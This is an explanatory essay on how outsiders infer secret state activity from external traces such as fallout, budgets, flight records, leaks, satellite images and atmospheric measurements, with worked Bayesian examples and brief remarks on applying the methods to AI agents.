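# Detecting what a powerful actor does from external traces alone

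## What external traces are and how to reason from them

Outsiders sometimes uncover the secrets of governments and companies without inside help, from evidence that the secret activity leaves in the world around it. Intelligence services, treaty monitors, journalists and human rights investigators all work this way. The Soviet Union's first atomic test is a good first example because most of the record of how the United States detected it is now public.

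The Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Five days later an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska carried filters that technicians found to be slightly radioactive after it landed. Burr (2009) notes that this was the 112th alert from the American detection network and that natural events had set off the other 111. More flights collected more dust, and several laboratories analysed it. On 23 September President Truman announced evidence of "an atomic explosion" in the USSR, without saying when it had happened or how it was detected (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949). Three days earlier, CIA analysts had repeated their view that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

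### The basic terms

An external trace, such as the dust on the filters, is evidence of an activity that outsiders can observe without the actor's cooperation or access to its internal records. Denying the activity does not remove this evidence. In April 1986, Time reported, Soviet officials insisted for six hours that nothing untoward had happened. Monitors in Sweden and Finland were already picking up fallout from Chernobyl, which had come in on winds from the east, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*.

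The operator is the company, state or person that runs a programme or an AI agent, and it has the internal records. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to take a series of actions with little human direction. The operator can usually look up what the agent did, but an outsider has to reconstruct it.

National technical means are a state's own remote ways of checking on another state, such as satellites and signals interception. Cold War arms-control treaties used the term and forbade the parties to interfere with one another's means, but deliberately left the term undefined. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues write in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* that this gave both sides some useful flexibility. They also distinguish monitoring, which is the gathering of information, from verification, which is the political judgement on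 whether a party has kept its commitments.

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is investigation using material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as public records, commercial satellite images and web pages. Official definitions differ slightly. The US definition, in the CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024), covers only work that answers a specific intelligence need. The UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) includes whatever a member of the public can observe, buy or request, but excludes anything an investigator learns by talking to individual internet users.

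A trace can be external without being open. A website's server log, which automatically records the requests the site receives, is external to the company whose agent visited the site, but the public cannot read it unless the site's owner shares it. Much of the best evidence about AI agents is also external but not open.

### Why large activities leave traces

A large activity needs things that it cannot make for itself. Its payments pass through banks, budgets and suppliers, and its materials have to come from somewhere. Before the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, CIA officers secretly obtained details of the distilled calcium that factories in Soviet-occupied Germany were producing. Bomb-makers need this metal to separate uranium from its ore, but Burr writes that the agency's estimators failed to consider the evidence. AI chips come through a narrow supply chain, and Scher and Thiergart (2024),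 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking the chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Data centres also need many other specialised components, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that their suppliers' documents could expose a hidden site.

Energy is even harder to do without. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a secret AI training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations spread over about two years. It would take roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, drawing 32 megawatts around the clock, as much as 26,000 homes. Hiding one trace often creates another. For example, an operator could keep the load off the electricity meter by building a private generator, but then the fuel the plant burns would not match the power it delivers to its known customers.

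Secrets leak through people who talk, defect or change jobs. The American government kept its 1949 detection method from the public for many years, but the Soviets learned it from spies at the British Embassy. Orders and data also have to travel, often over equipment someone else owns. Most activities change something outside as well. For example, a nuclear test scatters dust and a factory warms a river. Sometimes that change is the purpose of the activity, so the actor cannot suppress the trace without giving up the activity.

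The traces an activity leaves depend on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that smaller facilities leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. A single session by an AI agent is smaller than any facility and needs almost no money, power or staff of its own, so the main things an outsider can find are its contact with other people's systems and its effects on them.

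### Four questions, in order

An investigator with a trace has to establish whether something happened, what it was, who did it, and what it was for. The first step is called detection and the third attribution. The evidence usually weakens from each step to the next, as the 1949 case illustrates.

Within days, it was clear that something had happened. The first filter read 85 counts a minute, above a recently lowered alarm threshold of 50, according to Northrup and Rock's 1966 account in the CIA's internal journal. Between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts. Even so, on 9 September the CIA director could report to Truman only "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. According to Foreign Policy, intelligence officials knew that something strange had happened but could not say for sure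 what.

Chemical analysis of the mixture of fission products revealed their age and made a bomb by far the most likely source, but a reactor accident also releases fission products. The most direct test of whether there had been an accident was to measure the composition of plutonium in rainwater collected at Kodiak, Alaska, and that result came only after Truman's announcement.

The evidence for who was responsible was weaker still. Meteorologists tracked the air masses backwards, and on 22 September the Air Force chief of staff placed the explosion over "the Asiatic land mass", which didn't identify a government. Nobody seriously doubted that it was the Soviet government, but that conclusion relied on knowing who in Asia had a bomb programme as well as on the dust. Only a later search of old acoustic records placed the explosion at Semipalatinsk.

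The dust gave almost no evidence of what the bomb was for. In October the Air Force estimated that the Soviets could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. Burr comments that this estimate had little to do with reality, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951. The CIA's longer study of Moscow's intentions appeared in April 1950.

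A physical trace is usually better evidence that an event occurred than of who caused it or why. The event itself produces the trace, but several actors can leave the same trace, and one actor can do the same thing for several purposes. There are exceptions, such as a payment that carries the payer's name when it is unclear what the payment was for.

Uncertainty also compounds across the steps of an account. In Heuer's (1999) *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* calculates the probability of a story with several steps. If each step is 70% likely, a three-step story is 34% likely and a four-step story is 24% likely. An investigator who is 70% sure of each of the four answers, given the answers before it, should therefore be 24% sure of the complete account. People tend to average the steps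 instead, which leaves them 70% sure of the whole account.

### How far one trace should move the odds

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

**prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds**

The prior odds are the odds that the activity is happening before anyone looks at the trace. They come from the base rate, which is how common the activity is among all the cases under examination. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the trace is if the activity is happening than if it is not:

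$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{activity})}{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{no activity})}$$

In an invented example, inspectors have a list of 100,000 industrial sites, and one in every 1,000 hides a forbidden workshop. A test on satellite images flags 90% of the sites that hide one and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the test flags a site, how likely is that site to hide a workshop?

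The probability that a flagged site is guilty is about 8%, roughly one-eleventh of the 90% a reader might guess. Of the 100,000 sites, 100 are guilty, and the test flags 90 of them. The other 99,900 are innocent, and the test flags 999 of those. So 90 of the 1,089 flagged sites are guilty. In odds form, the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11.

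The 999 wrong flags are false alarms, reports of an activity that did not occur. The 10 guilty sites that the test failed to flag are misses. Most people would call this test very good, yet it makes both kinds of error. A flag raises the probability that this site is guilty from 0.1% to 8%, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 10,000. Because 8% is still low, a flag is weak grounds for accusing the site's owner, though it is an excellent reason to investigate further.

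The same effect occurs with more common activities. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes a pilot who reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked his plane. In tests he identifies such aircraft correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. The prior odds of a Cambodian plane are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17. This means there is only a 41% chance that the attacker was Cambodian.

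In real investigations, usually nobody knows the base rate, so investigators should try several values. If one site in 100 hides a workshop, a site with the same flag has a 48% chance of hiding one; if one in 10,000 does, the chance is less than 1%. A conclusion that holds only at one end of that range depends mainly on the assumed base rate.

The 1949 network is a rare case with an actual count of false alarms, since none of its first 111 alerts came from a bomb. Taken at face value, that count puts the prior odds that alert 112 was a bomb at about 1 to 111. Raising them to 100 to 1 in favour would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 11,000. The count is a rough guide at best, because the alerts were of several kinds and for most of that time there may have been no Soviet bomb to find. Still, it shows why a filter slightly over the threshold did not settle the question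 and why the Air Force sent up so many more planes.

### When two traces count as two

A second trace multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first. This means that among guilty sites, the second trace is equally likely whether or not the first appears, and the same is true among innocent sites. If the inspectors also check purchase records, and these too flag 90% of guilty sites and 1% of innocent ones, a second flag multiplies the odds of 90 to 999 by 90. The odds become about 8 to 1, and the probability of guilt rises from 8% to 89%. A weaker check also helps. If the records instead looked suspicious at half of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones, their likelihood ratio would be 10, and the probability would rise to 47%.

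Suppose instead that the second check is another satellite test, and that the first test's false alarms came mostly from cold-storage warehouses, which look like workshops in any infrared image. The second test still flags 90% of the guilty sites, but it also flags half of the innocent sites that the first test flagged. Given the first flag, the second test's likelihood ratio is therefore 1.8 rather than 90, and two flags mean a 14% chance of guilt. If the second report only repeats the first, the ratio is 1 and the chance of guilt stays at 8%, no matter how many times the report is repeated.

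It helps to ask which errors a second source could catch. In 1949 the contractor Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory both analysed the filter material and agreed. That guarded against a mistake in one laboratory, but less well against a flaw in their shared methods, since a Los Alamos chemist had helped Tracerlab develop its techniques. It did not guard against contamination of the aircraft, which was a real concern. Northrup and Rock report that some planes had set off earlier alarms because they still carried radioactivity from American tests in the Pacific. The British flights and the Navy's rainwater did guard against that error, because their material was collected separately, with different equipment and in different places.

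The usual problem with online material is circular reporting, in which several accounts come from one origin. OHCHR advises investigators to trace each item to its original source where they can, and to say "the first copy found online" rather than "the first copy online", because an earlier copy may have disappeared or been shared in private messages. Ten people who post the same screenshot of an AI agent's misbehaviour count as one source, while ten site owners who each find the agent's visits in their own server logs count as much closer to ten, unless they all identified the agent from the same mistaken list of addresses.

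### Traces of states and traces of AI agents

Several methods that outsiders use on states already appear in plans for checking on AI. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance, five include protection for whistleblowers, and two include financial intelligence. These proposals are mostly meant for finding and controlling chips. To find out what agents do with the chips, outsiders also need the methods in the other rows of the table.

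| What the activity needs or causes | Trace of a state | Possible counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| People | Leaks | User reports and insiders |
| Money | Budgets | Payments |
| Buildings and energy | Satellite images of secret sites | Images of data centres |
| Materials | Procurement | Chip purchases |
| Communication | Intercepted communications | Network traffic |
| Changes outside | Pollution | Downstream effects |

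## Budgets, flight records and leaks: how paperwork exposes secret state programmes

Even a secret programme needs someone to approve its funding, register its aircraft and file their flight plans, and each of these steps leaves a record. Some of these records are public, and others are held by organisations outside the programme.

### Reading a budget for what it leaves out

The US Defense Department publishes its budget as lists of programmes, with a total for each account. For years it left many secret programmes off the lists but kept their cost in the totals, so anyone could find the missing amount by subtracting the sum of the listed programmes from the total. In an invented example, if an account totals $40 billion and its listed programmes add up to $26 billion, $14 billion is unexplained. Some programmes are listed with a cost but described only by a code name. If those cost $3 billion,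 the estimate of secret spending in the account rises to $17 billion.

Harrison's *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (2009) used this method for spending on weapons and research from 1987 to 2007. He counted code-named lines such as Link Plumeria and Black Light. The budget documents for 2008 to 2010 gave the classified amounts directly. The 2010 request included $35.8 billion in classified funding, 17% of the department's total request for weapons and research. Adjusted for inflation, that was more than double the 1995 level.

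According to Reyes's *The ‘Black Ops’ of America*, Trevor Paglen, a geographer and artist who maps secret military sites, did a similar calculation and found a gap of about $30 billion a year. Harrison's think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, had published similar figures. Both started from the Pentagon's budget documents, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence. Paglen also wanted to know where the money went, which the subtraction couldn't show. Mother Jones (2009) describes him on the 18th floor of a Las Vegas casino, watching charter flights between the city's airport and secret desert bases.

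Although the residual is good evidence of how much the government spends in secret, it is poor evidence of which agencies spend it. More than 80% of the classified money in Harrison's 2010 figures was in the Air Force's budget, but part of that money is thought to go to intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) puts the Air Force Department's 2025 request for such "pass-through" money at $45.1 billion. In *Bid to Rectify the “Black Budget” Fails* (2018), Aftergood objects that this practice makes the published budget misleading as well as incomplete.

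The same primer counts $89.9 billion in lines marked as classified across the whole 2025 defence request, including operating costs, which Harrison's figure left out. The true total may be higher, because some secret programmes may be funded through lines without that mark. The method also works only if the government keeps publishing its budget lines. In October 2025 the Pentagon classified its plan for spending an additional $150 billion, according to *DOD's decision to classify budget reconciliation spending plan draws concerns* (Bertuca, 2025).

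### Checking the estimates against the 2013 leak

In August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of that year's secret intelligence budget, which it had obtained from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. Gellman and Miller (2013) reported in *Revealed* that the request came to $52.6 billion for 16 agencies with 107,035 employees. The ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies, had been publishing the requested total since 2011, but outsiders had not known how it was divided among the agencies.

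Outside estimates of agency budgets varied in accuracy. CNN Money had put the budget of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, at about $10 billion. Secrecy News' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013) pointed out that the leaked figure was $10.8 billion, so the estimate was only about 7% too low. But the CIA's $14.7 billion budget far exceeded outside estimates. Knowing the total did not prevent this mistake, because an underestimate for one agency can be offset by an overestimate for another.

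The leak did not test the Pentagon residual, because it covered national intelligence, including salaries and operations, while Harrison had counted secret weapons and research, some of it unrelated to intelligence. The leak also did not make the government more open about how the money is split. The ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gave the latest request as $81.9 billion, again disclosing only the total.

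### Pricing the Soviet armed forces

Subtraction is useless if the published total is false, and Western analysts did not believe the Soviet Union's official defence budget. Walsh lists the obstacles to finding the real one: official secrecy, a rouble whose value in dollars nobody could fix, and military work spread across many ministries. The CIA therefore ignored the budget and started from the forces themselves. It estimated how many units of each kind there were, priced each kind, and added up the results:

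$$\text{spending} = \sum_i \text{quantity}_i \times \text{price}_i$$

According to *Russian Military Budget Expenditures*, only the CIA had enough data on Soviet forces to calculate what they cost. The agency did so in both dollars and roubles. The dollar figure allowed a comparison with American spending, and the rouble figure showed the burden on the Soviet economy. To express that burden as a share of national output, the agency also had to estimate the output. *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective on its economic work, describes how the agency built its own Soviet national accounts.

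In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the military's share of Soviet output from 6–8% to 11–13%. Nearly all of the error had been in the prices. Analysts had assumed that Soviet arms factories were much more efficient than they were, and so had priced their products too low in roubles. New information about actual prices roughly doubled the estimated cost of about the same forces. The military was therefore a much heavier burden on the Soviet economy than the CIA had thought, although it was no stronger.

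The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* describes an earlier warning sign, which economists called the GNP paradox. Soviet output was about half of American output and Soviet military programmes were at least as large, yet both countries seemed to devote about the same share of output to defence. An equal programme in an economy half the size should take about twice the share, unless weapons are unusually cheap there. This rough check would have pointed towards the revised figure.

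The argument continued after the revision. The economist Franklyn Holzman thought the dollar comparisons exaggerated the Soviet effort, partly because the CIA priced each Soviet conscript at an American volunteer's pay. The CIA replied that it also made the comparison in roubles, which makes American spending look relatively larger, and that the Soviet total was still larger.

William Lee, a former CIA analyst, and the economist Steven Rosefielde made the opposite complaint, that the agency underestimated the growth of weapons spending because it missed the rising cost of better weapons. Lee preferred to subtract civilian uses from the Soviet Union's published machinery output and treat the residual as weapons. Defenders of the CIA answered that this method magnifies errors. If machinery output is 100 and civilian use is 80, the residual is 20, but a 5% error in civilian use changes it by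 4, or a fifth. The Pentagon residual is less prone to this problem because its totals and budget lines come from one set of accounts.

Changes over time were also hard to date. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, which covers 1967 to 1977, put the average growth of Soviet defence spending at about 4 to 5% a year, but an average can hide a slowdown within the period. Even with satellites and a large staff, the CIA was still correcting the date of a slowdown twelve years after it began. By 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency had moved its start from 1976 to 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

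### Reconstructing the CIA's detention flights

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA secretly flew terrorism suspects to prisons abroad, a practice known as extraordinary rendition. It often used civilian aircraft, which attract less attention than military ones but must follow civil aviation rules. Journalists, campaigners and hobbyists used the resulting records to trace the flights.

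They began with the number painted on each plane. Plane spotters, who photograph aircraft as a hobby and share the pictures online, had recorded many of these numbers at airports around the world. Paglen began collecting flight data in 2002, after a friend told him about civilian planes that turned up at remote Nevada airstrips and then flew to places such as Guantanamo Bay and Afghanistan.

Investigators could use a plane's registration number to find its owner. Premier Executive Transport Services, a tiny Massachusetts firm with one other plane, was the first owner of a Boeing 737 numbered N313P in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) register, according to *The CIA's torture taxi* (2013). Premier was a shell company. The Rendition Project's *The Corporate Network* lists a dozen such firms, which had no premises or staff and existed only to own aircraft on paper. They needed others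 to fly and maintain the planes, and several used the same operator, Aero Contractors of North Carolina. Its crews usually flew to Dulles airport, near Washington, to collect a team of about 12 officials, according to the NC Torture Report. Investigators could then find more planes by looking for others with the same operator or owner.

Attempts at concealment also left traces. On 27 December 2004 the Washington Post named Premier and its other plane, N379P. AVweb's *Mystery G-V Disappears From Records* reported that about a week later neither the company nor the number was in the FAA's database. The Rendition Project's list of aircraft gives a second registration number for N313P. A new registration number defeats a search for the old one, but the aircraft keeps its manufacturer's serial number.

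Following company links also brings in planes that weren't involved in rendition. The Rendition Project's *Rendition Aircraft* warns that its database includes some aircraft only because of who owned or operated them. It claims concrete evidence that 16 aircraft were involved.

### What the Council of Europe could establish

Dick Marty, a Swiss politician, investigated alleged secret detentions for the 46-state Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. He had no power to summon witnesses or demand documents. *Alleged secret detentions and unlawful inter-state transfers of detainees* (Marty, 2006) describes how his team took lists of suspect aircraft to Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, and to about twenty national aviation authorities. Flight plans show only what pilots intended, so the team also used records of route charges and actual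 landings. It then linked each plane's flights into circuits that began and ended at its home base.

Most of these flights probably carried no prisoners. Michael Scheuer, who had designed the original rendition programme, told the inquiry he would bet that 98% of CIA flights were for logistics, including coffee for officers abroad. If his guess is about right, the prior odds that a given flight carried a prisoner are 1 to 49. Evidence would have to be 49 times more likely with a prisoner flight than with any other to make the odds even, and a suspicious owner falls far short of that.

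Marty learned more by matching the flight circuits to former prisoners' accounts. Binyam Mohamed and Khaled El-Masri, who did not know each other, each described his own abduction. The flight records showed that one aircraft could have carried both men, within 48 hours of each other, on a 12-day trip in January 2004. This is strong evidence because neither man could have fitted his story to the other's, and the aviation authorities had no reason to make their records match either account.

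The argument about Romania was weaker. On the same trip, N313P flew from Kabul to Timisoara, landed just before midnight and left 72 minutes later for Palma de Mallorca. It did not need to refuel, since it could have flown directly to Palma in just over seven hours and had already flown longer legs. Marty concluded that the most likely purpose of the stop was to deliver one or more prisoners. He dismissed the possibility of a supply flight because the plane was on a rendition circuit, but it could have carried prisoners on one leg and supplies on another. His inference was reasonable grounds for the inquiry he requested, and he conceded that there was "no formal evidence" of secret prisons in Poland or Romania.

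Both governments denied the allegations. Poland said its records contained none of the flights, although Eurocontrol and neighbouring countries had records of CIA-linked planes using Polish airports.

A year later the inquiry had much better evidence. Marty (2007), in *Secret detentions and illegal transfers of detainees*, reports that two Polish sources supplied landing records for Szymany, a small airport near an intelligence training base. At least ten flights served the secret programme in Poland between 2002 and 2005, and at least six came directly from Kabul. One landed on 7 March 2003, six days after the capture of Khalid Sheikh Mohamed, the alleged planner of the 11 September attacks.

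The records also showed why Eurocontrol's data had been confusing. The CIA's usual flight-planning company had filed false plans that named other airports, and Polish controllers had guided planes to Szymany without a valid plan. But the raw messages in the air-traffic system contained the words "Poland landing approved". They also recorded that the planes had exemptions from normal traffic rules, which only a national authority can grant.

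By then President Bush had publicly acknowledged the detention programme, though not where it operated, and current and former officials in the United States and Europe had confirmed the locations to Marty in confidence. His committee now called the Polish and Romanian prisons "factually established". Nobody at Szymany told the inquiry they had seen a prisoner leave a plane. The airport manager had orders to bring Polish staff into the terminal while American vans met each aircraft at the far end of the runway. Marty needed insiders to establish what the planes were carrying, because the flight records showed only that they had landed.

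The European Court of Human Rights later confirmed the main conclusion, ruling in 2014 that Poland had hosted secret CIA prisons and in 2018 that Romania had. Also in 2018, it made the same finding about Lithuania, which neither of Marty's reports had identified as a host.

### What leaks add

Leaks can show what an actor was trying to do and what it called its own activities. The leaked 2013 budget listed the intelligence agencies' five main missions and their own assessment of their failures. They judged that in 2011 they had made at least "moderate progress" on 38 of their 50 most important counterterrorism gaps. Outsiders could not have worked that out from spending totals. Leaked Chinese orders about the Xinjiang camps included instructions for preventing escapes, which revealed more about the camps' purpose than pictures of the buildings did.

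Internal names help investigators connect one record to another. Marty's Polish sources told him that military intelligence officers guarded the training base under the cover of an army unit called JW-2669. An investigator who knows a name like that can search for it in contracts, staff records and other leaks.

### How to authenticate a leak

An investigator should first ask how a leaked document got from the operator to its current holder, and who could have changed it on the way. Its dates, job titles, formatting and file metadata should fit its supposed origin. Emails sometimes carry a cryptographic signature from the sending mail server, which can show that nobody has altered the text since it was sent.

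The contents of a leaked document need checking as well, but agreement with public facts proves little, since a forger can look them up. For this reason, the $52.6 billion total in the Snowden budget is a weak test, and so is an NSA figure close to the one CNN had published. The evidence is much stronger when an independent source later confirms a detail that was secret when the document appeared.

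The operator's reaction can also suggest that a leaked document is real. When the Post asked about the budget, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, defended keeping such budgets secret instead of calling the document a fake. Officials also asked the newspaper to withhold details that might endanger intelligence sources, according to the Press Herald, which reprinted the story. They would have had little reason to do that for a forgery.

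Forged documents about secret programmes sometimes circulate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that supposedly showed Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The agency quickly found that they were fake. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier.

A forger can also hide a false page among real ones. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that someone had altered documents stolen from the journalist David Satter before publishing them alongside genuine ones. An investigator therefore has to authenticate every page the argument depends on, even when other pages from the same leak have proved genuine.

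### What a genuine leak leaves out

A programme's absence from a published leak is weak evidence that it does not exist, because leakers release only some of the documents they can reach and editors publish only some of what they receive. The Post held back the most sensitive part of the budget document it had obtained, about 90% of the total. In 2005 it had also agreed, at the American government's request, not to name the European countries with secret prisons. The budget summary had no separate line for the CIA's armed drones, which came under a general $2.6 billion for covert action.

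A genuine document can still mislead, because somebody wrote it for a purpose. The 2013 budget was a request for money, so the agencies had reason to emphasise both the threats and their own progress. Its figures were what they wanted in February 2012, and Congress could still change them before the agencies spent the money.

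## Satellite images, air samples and supply chains: how physical traces expose secret state programmes

Outsiders can photograph a secret programme's buildings from space, measure its chemicals in the air and take apart its weapons left on a battlefield. Most of the work is interpreting this evidence, because none of it comes with an explanation.

### How an image analyst works

An analyst starts with each object's size, shape, shadow, brightness and texture, and with what surrounds it. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, explains that shadows matter because satellites usually photograph from almost directly overhead. From that angle, the St Louis Arch would be nearly impossible to identify without its shadow.

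The analyst then looks for a signature, meaning a feature or group of features that one kind of site needs and other kinds seldom have. Coal-fired and nuclear power stations both have generator halls, cooling systems and power lines, so these features don't distinguish them. Only the coal station has black heaps of fuel with conveyors leading to a furnace. In Bayesian terms, the generator hall has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for coal over nuclear, and the coal heap has a very high one.

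An analyst usually learns the signature from a site whose purpose is already known, searches a wide area for it, compares images from different dates, and looks for confirmation from another kind of source. At North Korea's Yongbyon uranium enrichment plant, for example, a coarse heat image from September 2014 showed a warm spot at one corner, and sharper ordinary photographs showed two banks of cooling units there. An image from January 2014 also showed white patches beside both banks, probably frozen vapour, which suggested that both had been running since the start of the year.

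Pabian advises analysts to treat any identification as a hypothesis and to qualify it with a word such as "suspect", "possible" or "probable", because readers take an unqualified statement as certain. His examples of misidentification include a cotton mill in Syria mistaken for a centrifuge plant and a hotel foundation in Iran mistaken for that of a reactor.

### Finding the Chinese silo fields

According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, used a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television to find a previously unknown missile training area. The area, at Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, covers 1,000 square kilometres, and China was building a new type of silo there under temporary shelters. Early images of one site showed a deep hole six metres wide, before a shelter went up over it. Later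 shelters were inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter.

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute in California, found the same shelters in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120, about 3 kilometres apart. Trenches, presumably for cables, linked groups of ten to what may have been launch-control centres. The silos were probably for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

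The field covers about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres), while a single high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles. Twenty-three such images would have covered the field, but only if someone had known where to point the satellite. Eveleth used pictures from Planet, whose small satellites photograph the same ground almost every day at a resolution of 3 metres. At that resolution, the domes that hid the silos from satellites were much easier to find than the silos. A silo hole six metres wide is only two pixels across, while a dome of 4,125 square metres, the size given in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, fills about 460 pixels.

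Lewis and Eveleth give the size of the field but not of the whole area searched, so readers can't work out from their account how often the signature appeared at innocent sites. The Federation partly answers this by saying it knew of no other group of inflatable domes on this scale in China.

The researchers then used older images to date the work. Construction at Yumen began in March 2020, but most of it took place after February 2021. They had at first told people that it all began after February 2021, and corrected themselves after checking the archive more carefully.

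Once the signature was public, others found two more fields within seven weeks. Kristensen and Korda (2021) summarised the position that September:

| Field | Who disclosed it in 2021 | Construction began | Apparent silos in September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Middlebury Institute, late June | March 2020 | 120 |
| Hami | Federation of American Scientists, late July | February 2021 | 110 |
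| Ordos | A research unit of the US Air Force's Air University, mid-August | April or May 2021 | About 40 |

The counts were approximate. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives 119 silos for Yumen, and Ordos was still growing. The Federation of American Scientists now estimates that the three fields can hold up to 320 launchers.

### Testing the silo explanation

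Some people suggested that the sites were wind turbines. This was reasonable, because China also builds wind farms in regular patterns in the same deserts. The Federation found one site laid out in a pattern similar to the silo fields, but with much shorter gaps. Sharper images of that site showed small turbine structures and no domes.

All 120 domes at Yumen belonged to one project, so either nearly all of them covered silos or nearly all covered something else, and counting more domes added little evidence after the first few. The best test came when the builders took the shelters down. If the domes had covered something harmless, the ground underneath should have looked different from the silos at Jilantai. By late 2021 the builders had removed more than 40 shelters, at least 29 of them at Yumen. Each of those at Yumen had covered an apparent hatch on a raised mound, with small buildings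 beside it and a road wide enough for a missile truck to turn.

US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. In an article for Good Authority, Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg argue that the command had probably known about the sites for a long time, and may have kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid domestic pressure for a harder line on China. Its statement is useful because it has its own satellites, but it also had an interest in drawing attention to Chinese weapons. The pictures of the uncovered hatches are better evidence because anyone could buy and check them.

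China neither confirmed nor denied the finding at the time. Chinese military observers told the South China Morning Post that such silos would be obsolete and too easy to attack (Liu and Huang). In July 2026 Chinese state television broadcast a documentary in which Cui Daohu, an officer in a military engineering unit, described building positions for missiles. The Croatian newspaper report *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (Jutarnji list, 2026) called this the first public comment on the project from a source tied directly to the Chinese state. But Cui didn't name the missile, and the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) took him to mean silos for the DF-5, an older type that China bases elsewhere. The documentary is therefore an admission that China has been building silos, but weaker evidence about these three fields.

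### What the silo count left unknown

The pictures did not show how many silos would hold missiles. Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that China was planning a shell game, in which a few missiles move among many silos so that an enemy must attack every silo. Eveleth was neutral. The United States had designed such a scheme in the late 1970s, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles, and the layout at Yumen resembled it. At that ratio, 320 silos would hold only 14 missiles.

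Kristensen and Korda thought the later discoveries made a shell game less likely, because one large field would have been enough for it. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how Chinese planners think. A planner who feared a very large attack might want three fields.

The best evidence since then has come from the US government. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military said China had loaded at least some of the silos, and its 2025 report said China had probably loaded more than 100. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* describes this as about a third of them. If the Pentagon is right, that rules out anything like the American ratio, but not a less extreme one.

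Outsiders can check the Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads only indirectly. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) could reproduce the estimate from visible forces only by assigning warheads to many of the new silos. The Pentagon probably made the same assumption, but this isn't independent evidence that the assumption is correct. Any forecast also depends on how many warheads each missile carries, which a photograph of a closed silo hatch cannot show.

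### Detecting a banned gas from its effect on the atmosphere

The silo hunters knew what they were looking for, but the scientists who studied CFC-11 noticed an effect first and had to work back to its cause. Factories once used this gas to make insulating foam. Because it destroys ozone, the 1987 Montreal Protocol and its later amendments required every country to stop producing it by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

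The gas still leaks from old foam, so finding it in the air proves nothing. What matters is how fast the total falls:

$$\text{yearly change} = \text{emissions} - \frac{\text{amount in the air}}{\text{average lifetime}}$$

In round numbers, the atmosphere held 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 with an average lifetime of about 50 years, so natural processes destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year. If old foam released 55,000 tonnes a year, the total should have fallen by 45,000 tonnes a year. An extra 13,000 tonnes of annual emissions would reduce that fall to 32,000. The total would still be falling, and only careful measurement over several years would show that it was falling too slowly.

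In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues used air from remote stations around the world to find that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have caused part of the slowdown, and they found with more detailed models that the true increase might be as little as half that estimate.

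Two other measurements made a new source more likely. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which suggested that the source was in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases, as it would if they all came from the same region.

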